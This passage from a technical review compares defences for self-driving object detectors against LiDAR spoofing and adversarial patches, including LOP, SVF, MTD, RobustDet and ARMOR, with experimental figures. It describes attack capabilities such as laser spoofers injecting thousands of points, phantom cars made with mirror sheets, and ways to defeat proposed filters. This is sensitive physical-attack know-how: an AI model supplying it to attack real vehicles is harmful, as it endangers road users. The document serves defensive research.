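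When the two directions are orthogonal, a compromise step halfway between them achieves 71% of the possible progress towards each goal. At 120 degrees apart, it achieves 50%. The attacker has to choose between the goals only when the directions are exactly opposite. Orthogonal goals would therefore slow an attack down, but the attacker could make up for that with more steps.

The attack may also have failed because of a poor search, since some arrangements of points pass both tests. Detectors report real cars and LOP usually keeps them, including some partly hidden cars with fewer than 200 points. An evaluator could check this by measuring the angle directly or by starting the search from a real car.

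### What one adapted attack leaves out

Xiao and colleagues did not adapt the copied-car attack, because it has no training stage to modify. But an attacker with copies of the detector and LOP could adapt it without training, by running a library of partly hidden cars through both models and using only the ones that pass. The votes would not prevent this, because the method needs no gradients.

Selection also helps the attack that they did adapt. If one attempt succeeds with probability q and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

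1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For LOP's best result on PointPillars, q is 0.1253, so ten independent attempts would give the attacker a 74% chance of finding a forgery that works. Attempts on the same scene are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower. But the attacker can make all ten attempts on a computer and use only the successful forgery on the road. The description of LOP's test doesn't mention repeated attempts, and it doesn't give the number of steps or the weight on each goal.

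A fuller test would use several attacks built for the filter, as Zheng and colleagues did for some of the patch cleaners. For LOP, it would need at least the attacks using smoothed votes and selected copies, and a search that starts from real cars, each with repeated attempts and a range of budgets.

### Where the 200-point limit came from

Every test of LOP on KITTI assumed that the attacker could inject at most 200 points per scan. Xiao and colleagues took this limit from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, which measured it on a Velodyne VLP-16, a LiDAR with 16 beams. The limit described what that study's equipment could do in 2020. KITTI's LiDAR has 64 beams, so the limit and the test data came from different sensors.

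The equipment, called a spoofer, detects the LiDAR's pulses and fires its own back after a chosen delay, which determines how far away the false point appears. Spoofers could create about 10 false points in 2017 and 60 in 2019. In their slides presenting LOP in 2023, Xiao and colleagues listed better attack equipment as a problem for future work and gave a new maximum of 2,500 points, citing *PLA-LiDAR*, a paper on laser attacks from the same year. Capraru and colleagues give a higher figure of 4,200, also for an attack from 2023.

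Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, went further with two fairly modest changes, a lens that keeps the laser beam parallel and electronics that time the pulses more precisely. From 2 to 10 metres away, they injected between 6,131 and 7,950 points into a VLP-16's scans and could arrange them in the shape of a car, a person or a piece of text. The points were off by about 10 cm within a scan, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 cm from one scan to the next.

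A convincing fake car just ahead takes about 2,000 points, so an attacker with this equipment no longer needs to trick a detector into accepting a sparse one. Sato and colleagues conclude that defences may fail if they assume spoofers cannot produce realistic shapes. They cite the 2020 paper that introduced CARLO as an example, and the same reasoning applies to LOP.

Their spoofer and its target were both standing still. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), built a system that finds a LiDAR with an infrared camera and tracks it with a motor from up to 110 metres away. They used it to inject a false wall into the scans of a car driving at 60 km/h, whose LiDAR was an older model, the VLP-32c. The average number of points depended on how far the car was from the wall:

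| Distance to the false wall | Points injected |
|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 410 |
| 10–20 m | 676 |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 |
| 30–40 m | 897 |
| 40–50 m | 623 |
| 50–60 m | 248 |

In a separate test at 15 km/h, a vehicle running Autoware stopped in front of the false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted.

The 200-point assumption is therefore out of date. An attacker's true capability is more than thirty times higher against a stationary VLP-16, but the best measurement against a moving car, in the 5 to 10 metre range that LOP's threat model covers, is only about twice as high.

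### What newer sensors prevent

In 2023, Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven LiDARs and could inject a full shape of their choice only on the VLP-16.

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | Points injected | Control over the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Full |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | Points come in pairs at equal distances |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | None |
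| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | None |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | None |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | A random part of the chosen shape |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | None |

With random timing, the LiDAR slightly varies when it fires each pulse. The spoofer can't predict that moment, and an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. A pulse fingerprint is a pattern that the sensor checks for in the echo. The XT32 seems to send pulses in pairs and ignore echoes with the wrong gap between them. The researchers had no laser of the right wavelength for the OS1-32, so its low number is weaker evidence that it resists spoofing.

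Sato and colleagues then simulated these effects on five detectors trained on KITTI. When the points were correctly placed, the forged car fooled each detector in 80% to 100% of cases. Random timing reduced this to between 16% and 34% on average. The detector's training data mattered just as much. A version of PointPillars trained on nuScenes still detected a car every time, even from as few as 10 points. The fingerprint hardly helped, since cutting the shape to 100 points lowered the success rate by only 3% on average.

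Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, and an attacker can design around them. In the 2023 study, the fingerprint also largely stopped an attack that hides objects by flooding the sensor with rapid pulses, a few of which have the right gap by chance. Faster pulses would match more often, but they overheat the laser. In the 2025 paper, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues fired the laser only while the LiDAR was scanning in the relevant direction, so it could cool in between. This version removed 96% of the points in the target area on the XT32 and 100% on another fingerprinted sensor, the Hesai AT128, compared with at most 20% for the earlier version.

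The flood scatters points at random, so it can hide a car but cannot create a fake one. It also gives a filter very little usable information. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), nobody can tell the attacker's points from real ones from the point cloud alone. The paper's method instead uses the full waveform, which is the complete light signal the sensor receives before it reduces each echo to a point. A filter that receives only the point cloud doesn't have this information.

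### What stronger spoofers do to a density filter

LOP relies partly on forged cars having too few points for their distance. If a forged car covers ten pillars, an attacker with 2,500 points instead of 200 can put 250 in each pillar instead of 20. That is more than the average for a real car with 2,000 points. The attacker can then use fewer points to match the density of a real car at any distance, so density no longer distinguishes forged cars from real ones.

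LOP would then depend on the shape of the parts. Position errors of 10 cm would make a flat car door look rough, and a classifier could in principle detect that. But LOP's training data contains no such examples, and better electronics would reduce the errors.

The 35 cm shift between scans may be easier to catch. If the shifts are independent, the forged car typically moves about 50 cm from one scan to the next. At ten scans per second, that looks like a parked car jerking back and forth at 5 metres per second. A motion check or a tracker could test for this, although neither 3D-TC2 nor ADoPT was designed to.

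LOP's assumptions hold better on newer sensors. The XT32 limits the attacker to about 100 points, so the car they form is very sparse. Random timing spreads the points along the beams, which gives the car's parts the wrong shape even when there are many points. In both cases much of the protection comes from the sensor, so a seller who quotes LOP's results should say which LiDAR they apply to.

Nobody has yet published LOP's attack success rate for larger point budgets. A useful test would run the adaptive attacks with 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 6,000 points, add the position errors that Sato and colleagues measured, and use scans from the LiDAR model the attacker targets. It should also include the Horizon's 19,182 scattered points, because some pillars might be dense enough to pass the filter by chance.

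### A phantom car made from missing points

A budget counted in injected points also doesn't cover attacks that inject none. In *Invisible but Detected* (2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues created phantom cars by laying a mirror sheet, 5 metres long and about 1.5 metres wide, flat on the road. The sheet reflects the laser beams away from the sensor. This leaves a gap in the road's points that resembles the shadow behind a car, and the detector reports a car there.

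The attack works because KITTI's annotators drew boxes around cars that the LiDAR had barely recorded, or not at all. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 contain no points and 2,820 contain ten or fewer. Detectors trained on these labels learn that an empty patch can be a car. The mirror attack failed against PointPillars trained on nuScenes or Lyft, which label only objects with LiDAR points, and relabelling KITTI in the same way made the attack much less effective.

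In a test on a real road with 50 scans at each distance, PointPillars detected a phantom in 100% of scans at 10 metres and 98% at 15 metres, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 metres. SECOND-IoU detected one in 98% of scans at 10 metres and in few or none at the other distances. PointRCNN, which works from individual points, never detected a phantom in simulation. These rates also depend on a very low confidence threshold of 0.1. Xiao and colleagues used 0.5 for PointPillars, and a threshold that high might remove many of the phantoms. Water droplets on the mirror spoil the effect.

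Kobayashi and colleagues propose an output filter called BBValidator. It raises the bottom of each box slightly to exclude the road surface, then deletes the box if too few points remain inside. With the bottom raised by 5 cm and a minimum of eight points, it removed the phantom from all 111 attacked scans. Clean AP on KITTI stayed within about 0.01 percentage points of the original 77.29% at every setting tested.

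However, they found the successful settings on the same 111 scans, and they did not test an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker could easily put something on the mirror that is taller than 5 cm and returns eight points, such as a few bricks. The added points might stop the detector from reporting a car, but a detector that reports cars in empty boxes would probably still report one in a box with a few points. A spoofer could also supply these points with even a small part of the old 200-point budget.

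LOP may share the detector's weakness. Its training labels also count empty pillars as parts of objects, so LOP learns the same thing from KITTI's empty cars as PointPillars does. Whether LOP would delete the phantom depends on how it scores the road points at the edges of the box and whether it counts the empty pillars.

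## Training the detector itself to resist attack

Relabelling KITTI's empty cars made the mirror attack much less effective because it changed what the detectors learned. Adversarial training also changes what a detector learns, but it generates its own difficult examples. At every step, the trainer attacks the current detector, then adjusts the detector's weights to handle the attacked images better. The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break both used adversarial training, but they protected image classifiers, and detectors are harder to train this way.

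### The objective

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error low even when an attacker has made each image as harmful as the rules allow:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where no value in δ exceeds ε in size

- θ (theta) stands for the detector's weights.
- x is a training image, and y is its list of true boxes and classes.
- δ (delta) is the attacker's change to the image, with one number for each pixel and colour.
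- ε (epsilon) is the attacker's budget, the most that any pixel value may change.
- f(x + δ; θ) is the detector's output on the attacked image.
- L is the loss, which measures how wrong that output is.
- E is the average over the training images.

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the trainer approximates its solution with one or more gradient steps. The detector may therefore still fail against an attacker who searches more thoroughly.

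Most of the work on camera images uses an attack budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which changes an image visibly but not severely. An ordinary detector fails at much smaller budgets. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that attacks with a budget of 2 cut the mAP of an undefended SSD from about 72 to about 4.

### One training step

Zhang and Wang were among the first to adapt adversarial training to detectors. Later papers call their method MTD. One step works as follows:

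1. Take a batch of 32 images and add random noise to each, within the budget.
2. Calculate how the classification loss changes with each pixel value. Move every value by 8 in the direction that raises this loss, then bring it back within 8 of the original if it has gone too far.
3. Return to the noisy image from step 1 and do the same with the location loss, which measures errors in the boxes. Each image now has two attacked versions.
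4. Calculate the total loss for both versions and keep the one with the higher total.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the total loss on the images kept.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 and the noise makes it 103. If raising it increases the loss, step 2 moves it to 111 and then back to 108, the highest value the budget allows. If lowering it increases the loss, step 2 moves it to 95, which is within the budget.

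The detector trains only on attacked images, which probably explains part of its loss of accuracy on clean ones.

### Losses that pull in different directions

An attacker can target at least two losses in a detector, compared with one in an image classifier. Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of SSD's classification and location losses and found that they differed in size and often in direction.

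If a pixel has a classification gradient of +3 and a location gradient of −2, the total is +1. An attack on the total loss would raise the pixel value, which increases the classification loss but reduces the location loss. MTD avoids this conflict by attacking each loss separately and choosing between the results. In Zhang and Wang's tests, a detector trained on attacks against the total loss had a clean mAP of 38.7, compared with 48.0 for MTD, and was less robust. It also did worse on every measure than a detector trained on attacks against classification alone.

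*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports a similar result for a related method that uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. Attacking the total loss worked about as well as attacking only the classification loss, or worse.

Some detectors, including YOLOv3, have an objectness loss in addition to their classification and location losses. SSD doesn't need one because it treats "background" as a class, so its classification loss covers whether an object is present. YOLOv3 gives each candidate box a separate objectness score, and an attacker can hide a car by lowering that score without changing the class or the box. Training only against attacks on class and location may not prevent this, so *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) includes objectness in adversarial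 training.

### Giving each class equal weight

Another imbalance arises when an image contains many more objects of one class than another. If it contains nine people and one dog, an attack on the average loss can concentrate on the people and leave the dog almost untouched, so the detector gets little training on attacked dogs. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (Chen, Kung and Chen, 2021) introduced CWAT, which averages the attack's loss within each class and then across classes, so the dog counts for half of the total instead of a tenth. CWAT also caps each object's classification and location losses at 6, so that one badly detected object can't dominate the attack.

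The benefit of balancing classes in CWAT depends on how many classes share an image. On COCO, whose images are more crowded, CWAT reached an mAP of 14.2 under an attack on classification, compared with 10.0 for a version that capped the losses but did not balance the classes. On PASCAL VOC, where most images contain few classes, CWAT did slightly worse than the unbalanced version, with an mAP of 22.4 against 22.9.

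CWAT's protection also varied widely between classes, which mAP doesn't show because it averages across them. Under an attack designed to hit every class, CWAT's AP on VOC was 43.5 for cars, 31.6 for people and 3.3 for cows.

### RobustDet and the conflict between clean and attacked images

MTD and CWAT both lower clean mAP by about 24 points. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) looked for the cause by briefly training an MTD detector on attacked images, which raised its loss on most clean ones. Training on clean images also raised the loss on most attacked ones, though by less, so the two tasks apparently conflict when they share one set of weights.

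Their other evidence is less clear. They measured how strongly the weight gradients from clean and attacked images overlapped, and treated any large overlap as interference. But when two gradients point the same way, a training step that helps with one kind of image should help with the other too. Only the negative values, which they found in the first few layers, indicate a conflict.

Their detector, RobustDet, uses different weights for different images. A small network called the discriminator first examines the image and outputs a set of proportions that add up to 1. Each convolution layer has several alternative sets of weights, which it mixes in those proportions:

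weights used = π₁ × (set 1) + π₂ × (set 2) + … + πₘ × (set M)

If a RobustDet layer mixes two sets of weights in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1, a weight that is 0.2 in the first set and 0.8 in the second becomes 0.26. Training pushes the proportions for clean and attacked images apart, so they use largely different weights. A second version of RobustDet also learns to reconstruct the clean image from its internal features, which helps keep the effects of the attack out of those features.

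The table compares the three methods on VOC, all with SSD and a budget of 8. The attacks differed, so each method is listed under the undefended detector from its own paper.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Attack on classification | Attack on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MTD (2019) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |
| Undefended | 75.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| CWAT (2021) | 51.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 |
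| Undefended | 77.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| RobustDet with reconstruction (2022) | 74.8 | 45.9 | 49.1 |

RobustDet lost almost no accuracy on clean images and was also the most robust of the three. Its boxes on those images typically had a confidence of about 0.95, compared with 0.7 for MTD, so fewer of them would fall below a strict threshold.

The detector still performs much worse under attack than on clean images. Chen and colleagues, who built the module that compares two vision tasks, put the gap at about 20 mAP points at best. On VOC, it ranges from 18 to 34 points, depending on the attack and the version of RobustDet. On COCO, it is 12 to 20 points, but clean mAP is only 36 or 37, so the attacks still remove between a third and just over half of it.

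RobustDet's results also depend on the discriminator, which an attacker could try to fool. Dong and colleagues trained the discriminator to resist this, and without that training the mAP under one attack fell from 42.4 to 37.9. But all their test attacks targeted the detector's ordinary losses. A stricter test would use attacks designed to fool the detector while making the discriminator classify the attacked image as clean.

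The method also lost about a third of its clean mAP when Chen and colleagues rebuilt it on Faster R-CNN, though the original had lost little. They used an attack budget of 16 instead of 8, which may partly explain the weak result under attack. Small objects, which would include distant pedestrians, did especially badly, with an attacked mAP of 2.4 compared with 11.9 for large objects.

### Starting from a robust backbone

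MTD and RobustDet try to make the whole detector robust using detection data. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2025) focuses on the backbone. Both heads depend on the backbone's features, so an attack that corrupts the features can damage both the classes and the boxes. A builder can start with a backbone already adversarially trained on a large collection of photographs, then train the detector around it.

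A backbone can be trained on photographs with one label each, which are much easier to collect than images with a box around every object. However, a suitable backbone may not exist for a company's detector or sensor. LiDAR is harder because a backbone trained on photographs can't process a point cloud.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network can also be hard to attack because small changes to the image have only small effects on its output. The Lipschitz constant K of a network g measures this sensitivity:

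‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K × ‖δ‖

The double bars stand for overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared values. If K is 1, the output can never change by more than the input did. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 16 layers with a constant of 1.5 could together enlarge a change by a factor of about 657, while layers with a constant of 1 cannot enlarge it.

In LipSSD, Lébé and colleagues applied this limit to nearly every layer of SSD. Each constrained convolution preserves the size of its input as closely as possible. Capping the size would also limit the constant, but signals would fade over many layers, making training harder. One pooling layer can still triple a change in its input, and the head that predicts box coordinates has no limit because nobody knows how well constrained networks can learn such outputs. LipSSD therefore has no certificate like DetectorGuard's,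 and the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against attacks.

A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies the output of each convolution by a scaling factor. This raises the constant and makes the detector more accurate on clean images, but less robust.

### The temperature setting and the clean cost

Lébé and colleagues control the balance between accuracy and robustness with a temperature, τ (tau), in the classification loss:

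loss = (1/τ) × cross-entropy(τ × class scores, true class)

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 1 point. With τ = 1, the loss is 0.31, so training continues to widen the lead. With τ = 10, the loss is almost zero, and training concentrates on objects the detector still gets wrong. A low temperature therefore produces wider leads, so an attacker needs a larger change to overturn them, while a high temperature produces more correct answers with narrower leads.

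The builder can train several versions of the detector at different temperatures and choose among them. Temperature appears only in the classification loss, but it also affected robustness to attacks on box location. Lébé and colleagues suggest that it changes the backbone's features, which fits Li and colleagues' emphasis on the backbone.

On VOC, clean mAP fell from 78.7 for ordinary SSD to 65.1 for SLipSSD and 56.6 for LipSSD, perhaps partly because a constrained network cannot start from ordinary pretrained weights. The drop nearly disappeared on KITTI's camera images, which have only three classes. Ordinary SSD reached 79.8, SLipSSD 80.0 and LipSSD 76.8. Under a hiding attack with a budget of 3, ordinary SSD fell to 1.6, SLipSSD to 43.2 and LipSSD to 64.9, although neither SLipSSD nor LipSSD had trained on attacked images.

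### Where the 15-point gain comes from

Lébé and colleagues also combined their design with MTD. They trained on attacks against classification and location, then tested four other attacks as well. DAG pushes boxes towards chosen wrong labels, and the other three make objects appear, hide them or change their labels. These are the mAP figures on VOC with a budget of 5:

| Attack | SSD | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD | SLipSSD with MTD |
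|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.7 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification | 0.8 | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Location | 1.7 | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Appearing | 0.7 | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| Hiding | 0.9 | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling | 0.5 | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points on unseen attacks comes from the last row, where adding the constraint to MTD raised mAP from 38.4 to 53.7. The gain was 3.6 points for appearing attacks and only 1.6 for hiding attacks. On the two attacks used in training, the combination did slightly worse than MTD alone. It also lowered clean mAP by another 2.9 points, for a total drop of 17.5 from ordinary SSD. At least on this dataset, a builder worried mainly about hidden pedestrians would gain little from adding the constraint to an adversarially trained detector.

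Lébé and colleagues obtained a clean mAP of 46.6 with MTD's original recipe. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics from each batch, and changing the optimiser raised it to 64.1 and also made the detector more robust. Some of the loss in clean accuracy reported in 2019 therefore came from how the detector was built and trained.

### What the budgets leave out

The results in the two VOC tables are not comparable because LipSSD and MTD limit the attacker differently. LipSSD's budgets limit the overall size of the change, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, while MTD's limit the change to each value. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values. Changing every one by 8 out of 255, as MTD's original attacker may, gives an overall size of 16.3, more than three times the largest budget in LipSSD's table.

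The KITTI images are larger, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A budget of 3 spread evenly over such an image would change each pixel value by less than half a step on the 255-step scale. Even a change this small can disable an ordinary SSD, but an attacker with direct access to the pixels could easily make a larger one.

Unlike faint noise spread over the whole image, a printed patch affects only a small area but can change it completely. If a patch of 32 by 32 pixels changes every value by half its range, the overall size of the change is 27.7, far above a budget of 5. Good results against faint noise are therefore weak evidence of robustness to printed patches, which need to be tested directly.

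### ARMOR: training with patches that nobody optimised

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) deals with patches on car roofs that hide the cars from an overhead camera. The training set had only 780 images, all from one street, and ordinary adversarial training on it was unstable and gave poor results.

ARMOR replaces the attacked images with much cheaper ones. It starts from YOLOv3, already trained to find cars from above, and continues in three phases:

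1. The detector trains on ordinary images from the street.
2. The trainer paints everything outside the true boxes black and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car, with a new pattern on every pass through the data. Painting out the background forces the detector to rely on the cars themselves.
3. The trainer adds ordinary images back, because a detector trained only on black backgrounds may learn to report anything that isn't black.

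No phase needs labels beyond the usual bounding boxes or gradients with respect to the image. The trainer also makes ten copies of each image with simulated weather, such as snow or fog.

The main measure was the detector's average confidence on real cars. A car normally needs a confidence of at least 0.5 to count as detected. In the table, transfer patches were designed against the original detector, and defence-aware patches were designed against the model in that row.

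| Training | Clean confidence | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch | AP, defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Black-background phase added | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The black backgrounds produced most of the gain against defence-aware patches, but at first they caused many false detections, which the third phase removed. Against the transfer patch, ARMOR also did better than PAD, one of the stronger input cleaners in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. PAD left the cars with an average confidence of 0.48.

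The advantage looks much smaller in the last column, where ordinary training reached an AP of 0.95 under the defence-aware patch, compared with 0.97 for ARMOR. AP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, so a car with a confidence of 0.14 still counts if the false boxes score lower. An operator might recover many of the hidden cars by lowering the detector's threshold. That could work for a fixed camera above one street, but would be riskier in a moving car, where new backgrounds keep producing new false boxes.

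Wang and colleagues made a serious effort to break their own defence. They varied the defence-aware attack in five ways, and the average confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The strongest attack, at 0.48, started from a random patch instead of one that already fooled the original detector. That average is just under the usual threshold, so an informed attacker could hide a substantial share of the cars. Combining several of the changes might make the attack even stronger.

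With a printed patch on a car roof, ARMOR's average confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for a detector with ordinary training. This was a transfer patch, so the test did not include an attacker who knew about ARMOR. In a test with fast-moving toy cars and no patch, motion blur reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.65, while the ordinary detector's stayed at 0.95. The cars in the training images were not blurred, and a detector that relies only on the car cannot use the background when the car looks different.

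The main test set was also small, with 63 images from the end of the same video feed as the training images. It may have shown few cars or lighting conditions that the detector had not already seen. Results were similar at a second site, a car park filmed by a drone, with a confidence of 0.71 under the defence-aware patch. ARMOR is promising for fixed cameras with little data, but these tests don't cover a detector that must recognise many classes from a moving car.

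### SVF: adding a score to every LiDAR point

LiDAR attackers add, remove or move points, and have no close equivalent to making faint changes to every pixel of an image. Sequential View Fusion (SVF), from the researchers who developed CARLO, changes the detector's input and architecture without training on attacked scans.

SVF first projects the point cloud into a front view, an image of the scene from the sensor's position. Each point's horizontal and vertical angles determine its column and row. In this view, a van and the car partly hidden behind it appear next to each other, although they may be 20 metres apart. A network can therefore learn that a car with missing parts should have something in front of it. A forged car has missing parts but nothing in front of it, and its few points are scattered among those of the road or wall behind.

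A segmentation network then assigns each point in the front view a probability of belonging to a vehicle. SVF appends this probability to the point's original coordinates, and the detector trains from scratch on these extended points.

Two earlier designs, MV3D and MVF, also used a front view but combined it with the other features inside the detector. The researchers rebuilt both and found them as easy to fool as the original PointPillars, because they relied mostly on the other features. The separate score makes it much harder for the detector to rely on those features alone.

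SVF reduced the average attack success rate from about 80% to 2.3%, and from over 95% to below 4.5% for forgeries with the most points. CARLO had reduced these rates to 5.5% and 9.5%, respectively. Without attacks, SVF modestly lowered AP on moderately difficult cars in KITTI, from 76.87% to 74.12% with PointPillars and from 78.58% to 76.56% with PointRCNN. The researchers attribute this drop to segmentation scores being distributed differently on the training scans than on new scans.

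In an adaptive attack on the segmentation network, the average score of the forged points never reached 0.2, while real vehicles averaged 0.73. But the attack could only rotate the forged car or move it as a whole. An attacker who placed each point separately would have far more freedom, and modern spoofers can inject many more than the 200 points used in these tests. With enough points to form a complete car, the forgery would no longer look sparse in the front view.

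### Training LiDAR detectors on attacks

The same researchers also tried to defend detectors by training them on forged cars. They generated 100 forgeries with 60 points each, inserted two into every KITTI training scan in places where nothing blocked the view, and retrained two detectors. They then attacked the detectors with other forgeries of the same size.

| Detector | ASR before | ASR after | Forgeries prevented |
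|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 83.6% | 70.1% | 16% |
| PointRCNN | 88.3% | 79.7% | 10% |

This small gain came with a drop of more than 10% in AP on KITTI's hardest cars for both detectors. Many of those cars are partly hidden, so they have few points, like the forgeries. The detectors seem to have become less likely to report any car with few points, without learning to check whether something was blocking the view.

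This was a weak form of adversarial training because the forgeries stayed the same, whereas MTD makes new attacks against the current weights at every step. A stronger version might lower the ASR further, but it would face the same difficulty as long as the detector could not reliably tell a forged car from a partly hidden one. SVF's better results suggest that the detector needed different information more than additional examples.

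Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, made printed shapes that hide a car from the detector when placed on the car's roof, and also studied training on such objects as a defence. But an attacker can change the object, and training on rooftop shapes doesn't cover boards hanging beside the car. That fits the marginal benefit that Zhang and colleagues, who built the LiDAR input cleaner, reported for adversarial training against objects that hide cars.

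### How long the training takes

Retraining a detector takes longer than training a small filter, but both are quick on KITTI. Xiao and colleagues report 1.2 to 5.0 hours for retraining with SVF and 0.41 to 0.77 hours for training the LOP filter. They used the training time of an ordinary detector as an estimate for SVF. The true time is probably longer, because SVF also needs a trained segmentation network.

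SVF does not generate attacks during training. Adversarial training does, and most of its extra cost comes from the additional passes through the network:

| Method | Approximate cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| LipSSD | 2 times |
| MTD, one gradient step for each of two losses | 3 to 4 times |
| Attack with ten gradient steps | 11 times |
| Fast version of CWAT | About the same |

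Lébé and colleagues measured the LipSSD figure, and they report that the finished detector runs no slower than ordinary SSD. The other three figures are estimates from the number of passes. The fast version of CWAT saves time by using each pass both to improve the attack and to adjust the weights. It also uses each batch four times in a row, so it goes through the dataset a quarter as many times.

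If ten-step adversarial training takes 11 times as long as ordinary training, the 1.2 to 5.0 hours on KITTI would become 13 to 55 hours. KITTI is small, however, with about 5,000 training images in the LipSSD tests. For a company with 500,000 scans, the same number of passes through the data would take 100 times as long. On the original hardware, LOP would take 41 to 77 hours, an ordinary detector 120 to 500 hours, and ten-step adversarial training 1,320 to 5,500 hours. A company would divide the work among many processors and probably make fewer passes, but the ratios would be similar. A difference of hours on KITTI can become months of processor time on a commercial dataset, and the company would have to repeat much of that work whenever it retrained the detector.

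## Choosing a module, robust training or both

Xiao and colleagues did not compare LOP with robust training. They also left SVF out of their defence tests because it requires retraining the whole detector, though they admit that most self-driving companies could afford this. A search found no later study that tests an objectness filter and an adversarially trained detector against the same attacks. Anyone choosing between the two has to rely on separate experiments and the few studies that compare robust training with other kinds of module.

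### The closest direct comparison

*Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared adversarially trained versions of PointPillars with two input cleaners on KITTI. Two of the three attacks hid a real car, one with three pieces of cardboard and the other by injecting 200 laser points above it. The third forged a car from 100 laser points. The attacker had a copy of each retrained detector. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better, except in the last column.

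| Defence | Hiding with cardboard | Hiding with a laser | Forging a car | Clean AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 69.5% | 65.6% | 83.4% |
| Trained on cardboard hiding | 7.1% | 27.3% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Trained on laser hiding | 22.1% | 11.7% | 61.0% | 77.5% |
| Trained on forged cars | 88.5% | 77.2% | 5.6% | 76.2% |
| Trained on all three | 38.3% | 58.1% | 52.0% | 76.1% |
| Random sampling (SRS) | 59.5% | 49.4% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
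| RLDef, the search-based cleaner | 3.2% | 1.2% | 65.6% | 84.0% |

Training on forged cars made real cars easier to hide, probably because the detector became more reluctant to report any car. Training on all three attacks was a poor compromise, since an attacker who picked the most effective one still succeeded 58.1% of the time, compared with 69.5% against the undefended detector. But training on one hiding attack gave substantial protection against the other, so the weak result comes from combining attacks with opposite goals, hiding cars and forging them.

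An output filter avoids this conflict because it doesn't change the detector's weights. A builder could train the detector against hiding and use a filter against forged cars. Forging succeeded in 71.4% of attempts against the detector trained on cardboard hiding. If LOP removed 55% of those forgeries, as it did on average in its own adaptive test, the rate would fall to 32%. The attacker's best option would then succeed 32% of the time instead of 58%. This estimate is rough because the 55% comes from a different attack. The filter might also delete some of the hidden cars that the retrained detector had recovered.

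Xu and colleagues also recovered most of the AP that retraining had lost on clean scans. They ran the original detector alongside the retrained one and used the original's coordinates wherever their boxes overlapped. This raised the clean AP of the detector trained on all three attacks from 76.1% to 83.0%. This change cannot add or remove a box, so most of the lost AP must have come from badly placed boxes rather than missed cars. However, running both detectors raised the time per scan on a Jetson AGX Orin from 80 to 126 milliseconds, more than the 100 available at ten scans per second.

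Xu and colleagues propose a different defence, Hyper3Def, in which a generator network produces new weights for some of the detector's layers while the vehicle is driving. The system accepts a car only if at least two of four resulting detectors report it. Even an attacker with a copy of the generator succeeded at most 24.2% of the time. Hyper3Def took 31 milliseconds per scan on a workstation, compared with 10.5 for the undefended detector. It worked less well for pedestrians, where the forgery success rate fell only from 85% to 50%, and it may fail against an attacker who replays a recording of a real object.

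### The two options side by side

The last column shows how far each comparison can be trusted.

| | LOP as an output filter | Robust training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Appearing attacks; cannot restore hidden objects | Those used in training, sometimes at the expense of others | Separate experiments |
| Clean car AP with LiDAR | Up 0.3 to 1.7 points | Down 1.6 to 7.3 points | Separate experiments |
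| Added delay | 9 ms in Apollo | None, unless the original detector also runs | Separate experiments |
| Training time on KITTI | 0.4 to 0.8 hours | At least 1.2 to 5.0 hours | Same paper, partly estimated |
| Access needed | Boxes, point cloud and labelled scans | The detector's code, weights and training data | Follows from the design |
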